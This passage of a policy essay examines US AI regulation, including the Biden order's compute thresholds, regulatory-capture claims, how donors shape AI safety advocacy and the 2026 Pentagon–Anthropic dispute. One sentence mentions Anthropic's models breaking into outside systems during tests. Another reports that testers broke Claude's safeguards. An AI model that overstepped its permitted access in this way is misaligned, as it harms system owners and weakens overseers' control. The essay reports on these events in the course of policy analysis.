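Cruz's complaint about censorship has some basis in the order's text. The order defined red-teaming to include looking for "harmful or discriminatory outputs", so NIST could have asked companies to test their models' outputs on race or politics, and the companies would have had to report the results. But they would not have had to change those outputs, and the dangers the order itself listed for testing mostly involved weapons, hacking and loss of control.

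The cloud provisions were based on a stronger law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners in an emergency. Commerce was to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreigner who used their computers to train a large model that might help with cyberattacks. The companies would also have to stop working with foreign resellers who refused to provide the same information. These rules would have controlled business conduct as well as collected information, but they were aimed at foreign users, not American start-ups.

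### Duties on companies and instructions to agencies

Most of the order gave instructions to federal agencies rather than companies. Agencies had to write reports, guidelines and plans, usually within a year. The order only "encouraged" independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission to act, because the president has less direct control over them.

Many of these instructions dealt with issues unrelated to catastrophe, such as civil rights. The Justice Department had to report on the use of AI in sentencing, parole and policing. The housing department had to explain how fair housing law applied to software that screens tenants, and the Labor Department had to advise federal contractors on discrimination in hiring. The order also asked for guidance to states on when people could appeal to a human after a computer denied them public benefits.

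The order required the Labor Department to write best practices for employers on job losses, working conditions and the data they collect about staff. The department also had to make clear that employers must still pay workers monitored by AI for all the hours they work. The order said the government would ensure that personal data was collected and used lawfully and securely, and it promoted technologies that let people analyse data while revealing less about individuals. Other parts dealt with visas, patents, medical research and help for small businesses.

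The order's breadth makes it hard to believe that one movement wrote it. Alstott's testimony did not mention tenants, workers' pay or public benefits. But the breadth does not fully rebut Brian Chen's prediction that a focus on safety would push aside the rights of workers and tenants. Developers of the largest models had to report to the government, whereas employers could ignore the best practices on monitoring staff.

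The difference may reflect the available laws more than the priorities of Biden's officials. An old defence law let them demand information from AI developers. Companies already had legal duties on housing and pay, so the order told agencies to explain how these applied to AI. An employer who watched staff constantly but paid them correctly might have broken no federal law, and an executive order could not create one.

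Some of the order's instructions did prepare for stronger control. Officials had to take steps towards making safety guidelines compulsory for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. The Department of Homeland Security had to recommend ways to regulate the training, publication and use of models that might help someone make a weapon of mass destruction. The Commerce Department had to recommend policy on open-weight models. Andreessen could reasonably have read these instructions as signs that a second Biden term would bring tighter rules, even though in July 2024 Commerce saw no need yet to restrict open models.

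### What 10^26 operations cost

Whether section 4 hurt start-ups depends mostly on how much it cost to reach the threshold. Suppose a chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations per second during training and costs $2 an hour to rent. The calculation is then:

- 10^26 operations ÷ 4×10^14 operations per second = 2.5×10^11 chip-seconds
- 2.5×10^11 chip-seconds ÷ 3,600 = about 69 million chip-hours
- 69 million chip-hours × $2 = about $140 million

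A developer with 20,000 chips would need nearly five months. The $140 million covers only the final training run, not salaries, data or failed experiments. If the chips ran at half the speed or cost twice as much, the bill would be $280 million.

Very few start-ups could pay for a training run above the threshold. Commerce estimated in September 2024 that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and that all of them were "well-resourced technology companies." It also noted that all or virtually all existing models had used less computing than the threshold. The federal standard that Commerce used defines a small business in this field as one with revenue of at most $47 million a year. A company at that limit would have to spend three years' revenue on a single training run.

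The start-ups that came closest were therefore unusually rich, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and perhaps xAI. If one of them spent 333 hours a year on the reports, at $150 an hour, the cost would be about $50,000, or less than 0.05% of the cost of the training run. A cost this small does not support Andreessen's argument about fleets of lawyers.

Biology companies had a better reason to complain, because the order set a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. At the same prices, a training run of that size costs about $140,000, which a small biotechnology firm or a university laboratory could afford. The lower threshold made some sense, because a specialised model might help design a pathogen without being very large. Commerce proposed to cover these models in a separate survey and defined "company" broadly enough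 to include universities.

Start-up investors could also argue that the threshold might cover more companies over time. If chips became two and a half times faster at the same hourly price, 10^26 operations would cost only $56 million, and more companies would reach the threshold. The order directed Commerce to update the threshold as needed, so officials could raise it as computing became cheaper, but they could also lower it without asking Congress.

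A threshold that stayed at 10^26 operations would have been little barrier to entry, but it could have missed dangerous models. The computing needed for a given ability falls over time, so developers might eventually have built such models below the threshold, and they would not have had to report them.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a different measure. Companies would set their own limits based partly on pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Anthropic co-founder Kaplan (2026) replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it, because it does not reflect the later stage of training, in which models learn to do things like write code and solve science problems. He also noted that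 companies rarely share such data, which is an argument for some compulsory reporting.

### The requests that failed

The Center for AI Policy wanted much more than reports. In April 2024 it published a draft law, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. Jason Green-Lowe, the center's director, argued in its *Release* (2024) that private companies "lack the right incentives" to deal with the danger, so the government had to be ready to intervene quickly in an emergency.

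The AI risk blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the draft clause by clause in *RTFB*. The draft would have created a new federal agency and sorted models by how dangerous they might be. A model trained with fewer than 10^24 operations would initially face no restrictions. Above that, a developer would have to register its training plan and test the model every month. If the model scored 80 per cent on any one of a set of specified tests, the developer would have to stop training and report it.

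The developer of a model in the next category would need separate permits for the hardware, the training, possession of the weights and the release. Three randomly chosen officials, called AI judges, would decide each application, normally within 60 days, and the developer could appeal. Makers of specialised software such as weather forecasting systems could use a form shorter than two pages. The agency would later define an even more dangerous category, for which it might consider whether a developer had mathematical proof that its system would behave safely.

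The draft also gave the president emergency powers, lasting up to a year, to suspend permits, seize model weights or halt all frontier AI development. Anyone who defied an emergency order, or trained a model after the agency refused a permit, could face 10 to 25 years in prison.

At the prices used above, 10^24 operations cost about $1.4 million, which many start-ups can afford. Reaching the Biden order's main threshold costs a hundred times as much. Under the draft, these start-ups would mostly have faced registration and testing rather than permits, but a successful one could soon have needed all four permits. The argument that regulation protects large companies is therefore far stronger against this draft than against the order.

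Mowshowitz supported the draft's general aims but made a similar objection. The judges could consider an applicant's resources, abilities and reputation, so he feared they might keep out newcomers, or reject Elon Musk because the administration disliked him. He also thought that no dangerous model with open weights could meet the criteria, even though the draft forbade automatic refusals. He defended the emergency powers by asking what else a president should do about a system that posed an immediate threat. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the whole plan an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", meaning that it required government permission before publication.

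The draft included some protection against capture by industry. Senior agency officials could not own AI shares, could not have worked for a frontier developer in the previous three years, and could not lobby for three years after leaving. The draft also included exemptions from application fees for research and open-source work. A company planning to capture the agency would have been unlikely to ask for a rule that kept its recent employees out. Even so, the agency's power to grant permits could have attracted lobbying later.

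Congress did not pass the law. That October, in a notice on its *Model Legislation* (2024) page, the Center for AI Policy supported Commerce's reporting rule and urged Congress to authorise it explicitly. The group had earlier asked for a permit system, but this rule required only quarterly reports, and the next president could abolish it without Congress.

Senators from both parties also tried to go further than the order. The *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* proposed federal oversight of the hardware, development and deployment of the most advanced future models. According to MacKenzie's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, a later bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, would have created an office to test frontier models for extreme risks before release. The bill text published by the U.S. Congress cites the hearing at which Alstott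 testified to support the point that the government might lack the authority to respond to these risks. Testimony is a more open route of influence than RAND's drafts for the White House. It led to a proposal closer to what Alstott had wanted, but Congress did not pass that either.

Similar ideas returned in 2026. *Frontier Act section by section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, describes a bill that would require the largest developers to hire outside examiners licensed by the government. An examiner who found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have 72 hours to refer it to a cabinet secretary, who could consider an emergency order.

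### Does the order meet the test for capture?

Carpenter and Moss ask whether a special interest meant to shift policy away from the public interest and helped cause that shift. RAND plainly meant to influence the order, and its drafts make it plausible that it changed section 4. But nobody has shown that its staff meant to harm the public or protect AI companies.

It is harder to say what the public interest required, because Congress had passed no law to measure the order against. One modest standard is that officials should learn about serious dangers from new models without making it much harder for small companies to compete. Section 4 met this standard fairly well for general-purpose models, though less clearly for biological ones. It required companies that could easily afford it to provide information that officials could not easily get otherwise. By Buchanan's account, some of those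 companies disliked the duty.

The case for capture by large AI companies is therefore weak. They would have gained much more from permits, which the order did not create. The case for capture by a cause is somewhat stronger, because safety advocates got several of their concerns into the text and Alstott probably helped choose the threshold. But the White House turned his strongest requirements into reports and voluntary guidelines, so advocates did not get most of the control they had asked for.

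The final order has long sections on civil rights and employment, which makes it less likely that RAND's work took officials' time away from those subjects. Earlier drafts might still support that criticism, for instance if they contained firmer rules on hiring software that disappeared once RAND became involved, but no such drafts have come to light.

The complaint about secrecy is much stronger. Commerce published its reporting rule as a proposal and gave the public a month to comment. The White House did not have to do the same for the order. The public learned about RAND's drafts from a reporter, about six weeks after Biden signed the order. RAND's advice may have been excellent, but other experts had no chance to criticise it before it influenced the order. Publishing the drafts with their dates would show which provisions RAND suggested and which ones officials had already planned.

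## How funding and access affect what advocates say

In May 2025 the Center for AI Policy, which had asked Congress to require federal permits for dangerous models, was about to run out of money, and it closed soon afterwards. Open Philanthropy gave RAND another $2.5 million that month, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*. RAND's researchers had asked for less regulation than the Center. It is hard to tell whether donors pay advocates to be moderate, as critics could conclude, or give to people who were already moderate.

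### Two explanations for the same pattern

Funders can change the balance of opinion among advocacy groups without changing anyone's mind. Suppose five safety groups want to halt frontier AI and five want companies to report their test results. A foundation that prefers reporting funds four of the reporting groups and one that wants a halt, and the five unfunded groups close. The share of groups that favour reporting rises from half to four-fifths.

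Now suppose the foundation funds the five groups that want a halt, and the groups that favour reporting close. Four of the funded groups gradually switch to favouring reporting because they want their grants renewed. As in the first case, four of the five remaining groups favour reporting. An observer who arrived in the third year would have to find out what each group said before its first grant to tell the two cases apart.

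In the first story the money selects people, and in the second it influences them. Each explanation makes its own predictions:

| | Selection | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first grant | The group already shares the donor's view | The group holds some other view |
| After the grant | Its positions hardly change | Its positions move towards the donor's, and it stops criticising the donor's interests |
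| When the money ends | It says the same things with fewer staff | It returns to its old views |
| Groups that disagree with the donor | They get no money, or lose it | They get money and soften |

Selection can do harm, because in the first scenario the public hears from only one group calling for a halt, instead of five. People who need money may also guess what a donor wants and change their proposals before they apply. Comparing their statements before and after the grant would miss this influence.

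Economists have found signs of influence in a similar setting. Marianne Bertrand and colleagues, in *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), matched charitable gifts from large American companies to the comments that companies and nonprofits send federal agencies about proposed rules. Soon after a company gave to a nonprofit, the nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company, and its comments resembled the company's more closely than other nonprofits' comments did. The timing is hard to explain by companies giving to groups that already agreed with them, since those groups should have commented just as often before the gift. However, the money may only have paid for staff time to write down views the group already held.

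Government money may have less effect. In *Does Government Funding Suppress Nonprofits' Political Activity?* (2004), Chaves, Stephens and Galaskiewicz studied a national sample of 1,236 religious congregations and a group of Minneapolis–St. Paul nonprofits followed over several years. In both samples, organisations with government funding were at least as politically active as the rest. But counting activity would not reveal whether a group lobbied just as often while asking for less. Neither study covers AI safety groups, whose main donor was a foundation, not a company or a government.

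### What the grant records show

The Washington Examiner reported that Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021. The foundation's own records show a slightly higher total of $101.9 million, awarded as $55 million in January 2019, $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million that August. CSET described the money as covering 2019 to 2025, which averages about $15 million a year. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* lists a much smaller grant of $275,000 for a year's work from October 2024, about 2 per cent of Open Philanthropy's yearly average.

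Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, which explains the foundation's first grant to CSET, is good evidence of selection. The foundation thought Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, was unusually attentive to the risks of new technology and broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money. Helen Toner, a member of his founding team, had worked at Open Philanthropy. The foundation also warned that if Matheny left, it "would need to reconsider" its support. He left for the White House in March 2021, and five months later Open Philanthropy gave CSET the $38.9 million, so either it was content with his successor or its support depended on him less than it had suggested.

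In the same document, Open Philanthropy worried that regulating AI could be premature and might do harm, and that CSET might attract such regulation by accident. It also thought national security officials were often too focused on technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents and can encourage arms races. Former CSET staff later helped to design the chip controls, which pursued that kind of superiority. If Open Philanthropy was using CSET to steer policy, the controls were a poor result by its stated standards, although it may have changed its views by then.

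After Matheny moved to RAND, Open Philanthropy made six gifts for its work on emerging technology and security, worth $32 million in total, from April 2023 to 2025. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* records the earliest, for $5.5 million, and says Open Philanthropy had been impressed by his work at CSET and in the White House. The largest, recorded in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, was $10.5 million in October 2023, the month Biden signed the AI order. The other four, which Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy list separately, were between $2.5 million and $6 million each. Open Philanthropy also gave RAND $14 million for biosecurity.

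Matheny could spend all of this at his discretion. He put much of it into a training programme, a centre for China studies, RAND's graduate school and a research fund for policymakers. The donor chose a person it trusted and let him choose the projects, which again fits selection. But the arrangement could still influence RAND employees, because those who wanted money for AI work had a reason to please Matheny, even if no donor ever spoke to them.

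Outsiders may be unable to learn who gave most of Horizon's grant money. Grantable, a database built from tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million of this, or 39 per cent. Another $17.4 million, or 58 per cent, came through the National Philanthropic Trust, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Vanguard Charitable, which run donor-advised funds. A donor pays money into such a fund and later recommends where it should go. The tax filing names the fund's operator as the giver, and nobody has to publish the donor's name.

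Moskovitz and Tuna's share of Horizon's money could therefore be from about 40 to 97 per cent. The purposes given in the filings don't narrow this range, since one of these grants is listed as "Education" and another as "Health". Donors use such funds for ordinary reasons, including convenience, and Horizon may well know who they are. Zwetsloot has said that Horizon refuses money from donors who want particular policies, but outsiders cannot check this for more than half of its recorded income.

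### Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic

Moskovitz, the largest funder of AI safety work, owned part of Anthropic, a company that the work might restrain, and attended its board meetings as a non-voting observer. The stake that he and Tuna gave to a nonprofit in early 2025 was worth billions when Anthropic went public in November 2026, according to a New York Times article excerpted in Jacobine's *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026). The Washington Examiner had described the recipient as Moskovitz's charity, but his spokesman, Mike Levine, would not tell the Times which nonprofit it was.

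If the nonprofit spends the proceeds on AI safety, the field's budget will rise and fall with the value of Anthropic's shares. Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had joined the company by February 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

Moskovitz told the Times that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing," which suggests that these ties have not made him protective of the company. But a billionaire risks little by saying so, and a nonprofit with six employees might still hesitate to attack a company so close to its funder, whatever the funder says. One could test this by comparing how Open Philanthropy's grantees and other groups spoke about Anthropic before and after the transfer.

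### Why the Center for AI Policy closed

The Center for AI Policy's loss of funding is the best documented. Its director, Green-Lowe, appealed for donations on the Effective Altruism Forum in May 2025. The Center needed at least $1.6 million a year and had about $150,000 left. It had a staff of ten, including two lobbyists who covered all 535 members of Congress, and had held 406 meetings with congressional offices in less than two years. Green-Lowe said that Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and five other funders had all turned it down without offering specific criticism. Some preferred other projects, some no longer thought politics was a good way to promote safety, and some had heard from third parties that the Center was a poor use of money.

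The dates don't strongly support the idea that the Center closed because it asked for too much. It published its most drastic proposal, with permits and prison terms, in April 2024, and that year several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. By the time it published a milder draft a year later, which relied more on private auditors and less on a federal bureaucracy, its funding had collapsed. Control of the government had changed between the two drafts. Green-Lowe described the new one as more friendly to Republicans, so the Center was adapting to the people it needed to persuade rather than to its donors.

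Readers of his appeal offered other explanations. One who works in government relations thought that press coverage linking safety groups to their donors had made it risky for prominent people to fund work on federal policy. Another suspected, though without confidence, that big funders avoid groups that might slow AI down because they or their friends have invested in AI companies. That reader named Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic who had funded the Center, as an exception.

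The Center also hired too quickly, put some people in jobs that didn't suit them, and lost much of its founding team early on. Under American tax law, donors cannot deduct gifts to a lobbying organisation of its type, and many foundations cannot easily fund one, while research institutes have neither problem. These rules would discourage even donors who wanted strict laws, so the field's preference for research is weak evidence that donors wanted mild ones.

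Open Philanthropy had also stopped funding groups that were still operating. In October 2023 it gave the Center for AI Safety an "exit grant" of $1.9 million, enough for about a year. It later made a final grant of $423,500 to the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. Open Philanthropy did not say why it ended support in either case. Every other grantee could see from these decisions that renewal was not guaranteed, although the decisions did not consistently favor one political side.

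Whatever its cause, the Center's closure reduced the range of proposals that Congress heard. Green-Lowe thought that no other organisation combined lobbying in Congress, a public demand for mandatory rules on all American developers, and a grassroots network. If he was right, the loss resembles the first story about the ten groups. Donors can narrow a debate by declining to fund part of it, without persuading anyone to change position.

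### Grantees who opposed the companies

Money from technology investors has not kept all safety groups out of fights with AI companies. In 2024 the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and allowed the state to sue over serious harm. OpenAI and many investors opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

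The Center had financial reasons to keep quiet. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc* lists $13.0 million in grants to it for 2023 and 2024. Good Ventures gave $9.2 million of this, about 70 per cent, while Moskovitz still owned his stake in Anthropic. OpenAI's nonprofit gave $333,333 in 2024. The Center campaigned for the bill anyway. But Open Philanthropy had already made its exit grant, so the Center had no renewal from its main funder to lose. Groups still hoping for a renewal may have felt less free to campaign.

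OpenAI later put pressure on nonprofits without offering them money. In 2025, during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, it subpoenaed several groups that had criticised its restructuring plan for information about their funding and any links to Musk. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind their campaigns. Recipients called the subpoenas intimidation, and the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* mentions the accusation that the company used legal tactics to silence opponents such as the Future of Life Institute.

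A small nonprofit that receives a subpoena has to pay lawyers and spend staff time responding, even if it has nothing to hide. The tactic seems to have backfired in the short run, because one recipient, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, described his experience publicly and drew more attention to Encode's criticism. Subpoenas could still do damage later that is hard to see, for instance if a new group decided that criticising OpenAI wasn't worth the legal fees, or if donors worried that their names would come out in court.

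### Access and the test-ban scientists

An official can withdraw access faster than a donor can withdraw money, by not returning a call. American physicists learned this after the Second World War. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, became a leading government adviser. In 1949 he recommended against developing the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, and in 1954 the government revoked his security clearance. His advisory career ended that year, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). The formal case against him concerned his loyalty and his past associations with communists, but other advisers could see that he had lost his clearance after opposing the hydrogen bomb.

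The scientists who sought a test ban later in the decade had to accept nuclear deterrence to be heard. They could argue that a ban was compatible with American strength, but not that America should give up its weapons. According to a history quoted by a reader of Leicht, the public also became less inclined to see scientists on either side as objective experts once some had testified against the treaty.

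Scientists who did not advise the government were free to say more. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the atomic bomb project on moral grounds, began calculating the radioactivity from tests in 1954 and found that the US had greatly understated it. Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* says that newspaper coverage of his results increased public anger. In 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling started an appeal for a complete test ban, and 2,000 American scientists signed it within two weeks. The 1963 treaty was only a partial ban, much as the insiders' starting point would have predicted. It is unclear whether access changed the advisers' views or whether officials listened only to scientists who already believed in deterrence, though the historian's remark that advisers "had to" accept it suggests that at least some of them adjusted.

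AI advocates have mostly made a smaller concession, which is to keep some of their dealings with Congress private. Green-Lowe wrote that three congressional offices had accepted the Center for AI Policy's changes to their bills, including a change to keep safety officials financially independent, but that he could not name the offices without breaking Washington's norms. This secrecy kept further meetings possible, but it also prevented donors and voters from checking his best evidence of influence, and anyone else from criticising the changes.

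### Evaluators who need the companies' permission

Organisations that test frontier models depend on access even more. They cannot examine an unreleased model unless its developer lets them, and no US law has required developers to do so. Green-Lowe argued that this leaves evaluators with little bargaining power. He wrote that companies often give them an early version that lacks some of the final model's abilities, and that the tests are often rushed or incomplete. Even the AI Safety Institute, which had the federal government's backing, ran into some of these problems when it tested OpenAI's o1.

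An evaluator who wants to be invited back could leave out an awkward result. Less obviously, the evaluator might agree not to test for certain dangers, accept a deadline too short to find anything, or describe a failure in mild language. A developer can also invite only the evaluators whose methods suit it. In all these cases, the published report could be accurate in every sentence and still reassure people too much.

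The institute openly reported that its testers had broken Claude's safeguards, and Anthropic continued to work with it, which is some evidence that a tester can publish criticism and keep its access. A company that says it cares about safety would also look bad if it expelled a critical tester. Green-Lowe proposed making outside audits compulsory and letting a government office block a release when the audit was inadequate. The auditor would still need the company's cooperation, but the company would also need the auditor, so each could risk annoying the other.

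### Company money in politics

By 2026 AI companies and their investors were paying for political campaigns on both sides. Most of this money went through super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, and through nonprofits that don't have to name their donors. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Andreessen and Horowitz, before the midterm elections. One super PAC, Leading the Future, planned to spend $125 million that year to elect candidates who want lighter regulation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

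Its main opponent is Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. The group said it had raised $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Including the July gift, Anthropic had supplied a little under 40 per cent of what the group was known to have raised. Dario Amodei also made a separate personal gift, described in Baeza Garcia's *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (2026).

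Anthropic (2026) said that its donations to Public First Action were only for public education and policy work, and that the group could not use them to influence the election of any candidate. The donations could still indirectly increase election spending. Public First Action is tied to three super PACs (Axios, 2026), and if Anthropic's $20 million pays for policy advertisements that the group would have bought anyway, the group has $20 million more from other donors to spend on elections.

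A group that gets so much money from one company will find it hard to rebut Sacks's charge that Anthropic uses safety to capture regulation. Its officers may have wanted safeguards before Anthropic gave them money, and Anthropic may have funded them for that reason. But they would need unusual confidence to run advertisements criticizing Anthropic's own conduct, for example after its models broke into outside systems during tests, though such a campaign would be the best evidence that the money had not silenced them.

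### Leicht's warning about too few channels

Anthropic's sale of shares in November 2026 made much larger sums possible. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports an estimate that employees had pledged about $23 billion in shares to charity, which the company would match with roughly $53 billion. Anthropic had also put 5 per cent of its shares into its own fund. The seven co-founders promised to give away 80 per cent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but the company's filing describes the promises as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

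Only some of the money Anthropic employees give away will go to AI safety, and little of it can be donated yet. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) says that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and mentions global health and animal welfare among the causes hoping for some of the money. Safety groups have been disappointed before, and Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that possible recipients remember FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022 after its founder had backed work on AI risk.

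In *The Flood*, written some months before the sale, Anton Leicht worries about what would happen if the money arrived. He compares it to the Nile, which feeds the fields only if farmers have already dug enough channels. He argues that Washington has only a handful of established safety groups and most follow the same strategy, so new donors would either give those few too much or give nothing. Concentrated spending is also easy to attack, because opponents can point to a single network and raise money against it.

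Leicht's main example is a draft bill that Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, presented in 2026. It would have made the strictest state rules on frontier AI federal law and given CAISI more money and authority. In return, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development, a change the industry had long wanted. Safety groups rejected it. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan that, by Leicht's account, did not discuss the bill's effect on safety. One of them showed a candlelight vigil for dead children.

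Leicht attributes the groups' opposition to the draft more to strategy and allies than to donors. The groups expected a better offer later, and they had joined child safety campaigners, unions and populists to defend state laws. Most of these allies would never trade those laws for rules on frontier models. Allies can therefore limit what an advocate says, perhaps more strictly than donors do. Leicht admits that he liked the draft, and he doubts that it would have passed anyway. Americans for Responsible Innovation may also have sincerely judged that the state laws were worth more than the federal ones. Leicht is concerned that other politicians will have seen Trahan attacked for trying to compromise.

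Leicht sees the same problem in elections. In a Democratic primary in New York, the network around Public First spent heavily to elect Alex Bores, a supporter of AI safety, and Leading the Future spent heavily to stop him. Leicht puts the spending for Bores at $19 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, the favourite from the start. Leicht writes that congressional leaders have since encouraged members to take no position on AI. If he is right, spending by both sides has made politicians say less about it.

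Leicht proposes building many separate organisations early, with different politics and policies, and he expects some of them to argue with each other. Supporters of the present strategy reply that a small movement needs to concentrate its money to win. Leicht answers that extra money achieves little once a group has found a few champions and a message that works, and that arguments between safety groups might improve their proposals.

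His plan would help with selection, because if one donor disliked a proposal, another could fund it. It would do less about influence if the donors all got rich from the same company. If a strict law cut Anthropic's share price by a fifth, the $23 billion in employee pledges would shrink by $4.6 billion, whichever organisations the employees had chosen. Conservative and left-wing groups that disagreed about everything else could still share an interest in avoiding that law, at least until their donors had sold their shares.

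### Disclosure, more donors and longer grants

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard. Open Philanthropy published most of the grants described here, so critics can add them up. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, whose largest donor is Open Philanthropy, pays the salaries of reporters at Bloomberg, the Guardian, NBC News and elsewhere. When its fellow at NBC wrote about OpenAI's legal tactics, NBC told readers that the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in the story, helped to fund the Tarbell Center, so they could judge the article with that in mind.

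Disclosure reveals a tie but doesn't show whether it mattered, and it fails where donor-advised funds hide the donor. It may also discourage giving, if Green-Lowe's reader was right that publicity frightened donors away from federal work. And it does little about funding's influence on which subjects get covered. The Washington Examiner found that safety and regulation were among the most common topics in the Tarbell fellows' work, as one would expect when a donor pays for reporters who specialise in AI. The editors who hosted the fellows kept control of each article, but without the money they might have hired a reporter for another subject, such as housing.

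Having several donors protects a group if the donors decide independently. An organisation with five equal donors can offend one and keep 80 per cent of its budget, while CSET in its first years would have lost nearly all its funding if it had offended Open Philanthropy. The Center for AI Policy still failed after approaching many donors, partly because some of them had heard the same poor opinion of it from other people. When funders know each other, eight donors may make only two or three independent judgements.

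Long fixed-term grants also reduce a donor's influence. CSET's director, Dewey Murdick, said that its funding let researchers choose important topics "without being wedded to short-term project deliverables." For most of a five-year grant, a think tank can publish something its donor dislikes without immediately losing funding. The pressure returns as renewal approaches, and CSET described its own renewal as a vote of confidence in its "policy outcomes" as well as its work. A donor could rule out renewal from the start, but the group would then have to please whoever might fund it next.

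A group funded by small donations from the public would not have to depend on foundations or companies. The Center for AI Policy accepted gifts of up to $10,000 through its website. To cover its minimum budget, it needed 160 people to give the full amount every year, and it did not find that many in time.

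## Whether state control of AI needs safety advocates in office

The Trump administration was hostile to AI safety advocates but still sought control over AI, which suggests that such control does not depend on having advocates in office. The administration did reduce federal control at first. Trump rescinded the Biden AI order on his first day, and with it the only binding federal rule aimed at frontier models. But in 2026 his administration tried to stop military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, set up a classified process for examining new models, and imposed export controls that took two of Anthropic's models offline for 18 days.

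These events are the closest available test of the critics' charge, but a weak one, because much else changed at the same time. AI models became far better at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Some of the advocates' work also remained, including a testing office that Trump's officials kept under a new name and the practice of showing new models to the government before release. Some of Biden's AI officials had gone to Anthropic, which still dealt with the government. Nobody can know what a second Biden administration would have done with the same models. The events of 2026 can therefore show that state control may grow without safety advocates in federal posts, but the advocates' earlier work may still have made a difference.

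### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The armed forces began using Claude in 2024, according to a court order excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic loosened its usual terms for this work but kept two contractual bans, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to a later ruling described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.

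The two sides disagreed about who sets the limits. If the law allowed officials to buy Americans' location data and search it for patterns, an "any lawful use" clause would let the Pentagon use Claude to search the records of millions of people. Anthropic's terms would prohibit that search even though it was legal. Anthropic maintained that its exceptions covered only these broad kinds of use and that operational decisions belonged to the military. In a statement that February, it said it had also offered to help make autonomous weapons more reliable, but the department had not accepted.

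The dispute then moved quickly:

- 24 February: Hegseth meets Dario Amodei and gives him until 27 February to accept the clause.
- 26 February: Anthropic refuses.
- 27 February: Trump orders federal agencies, in a social media post, to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth posts that the company is a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor, supplier or partner may do any business with it.
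- 3 March: Hegseth makes a formal finding of risk under a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing.
- 6 March: The Pentagon's chief information officer orders the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Anthropic said the government had reserved the "supply chain risk" label for American adversaries and had never before applied it to an American company. The law firm Wiley, in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, noted a tension in Hegseth's post, in which he called Anthropic a national security risk but also said it would keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months.

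Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on more than one law, and the courts reached opposite results. In California, Judge Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) calls the government's record "slim", and Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that Lin found "unlawful retaliation". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, gave the best argument for the Pentagon. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of essential military software keeps control over its lawful uses.

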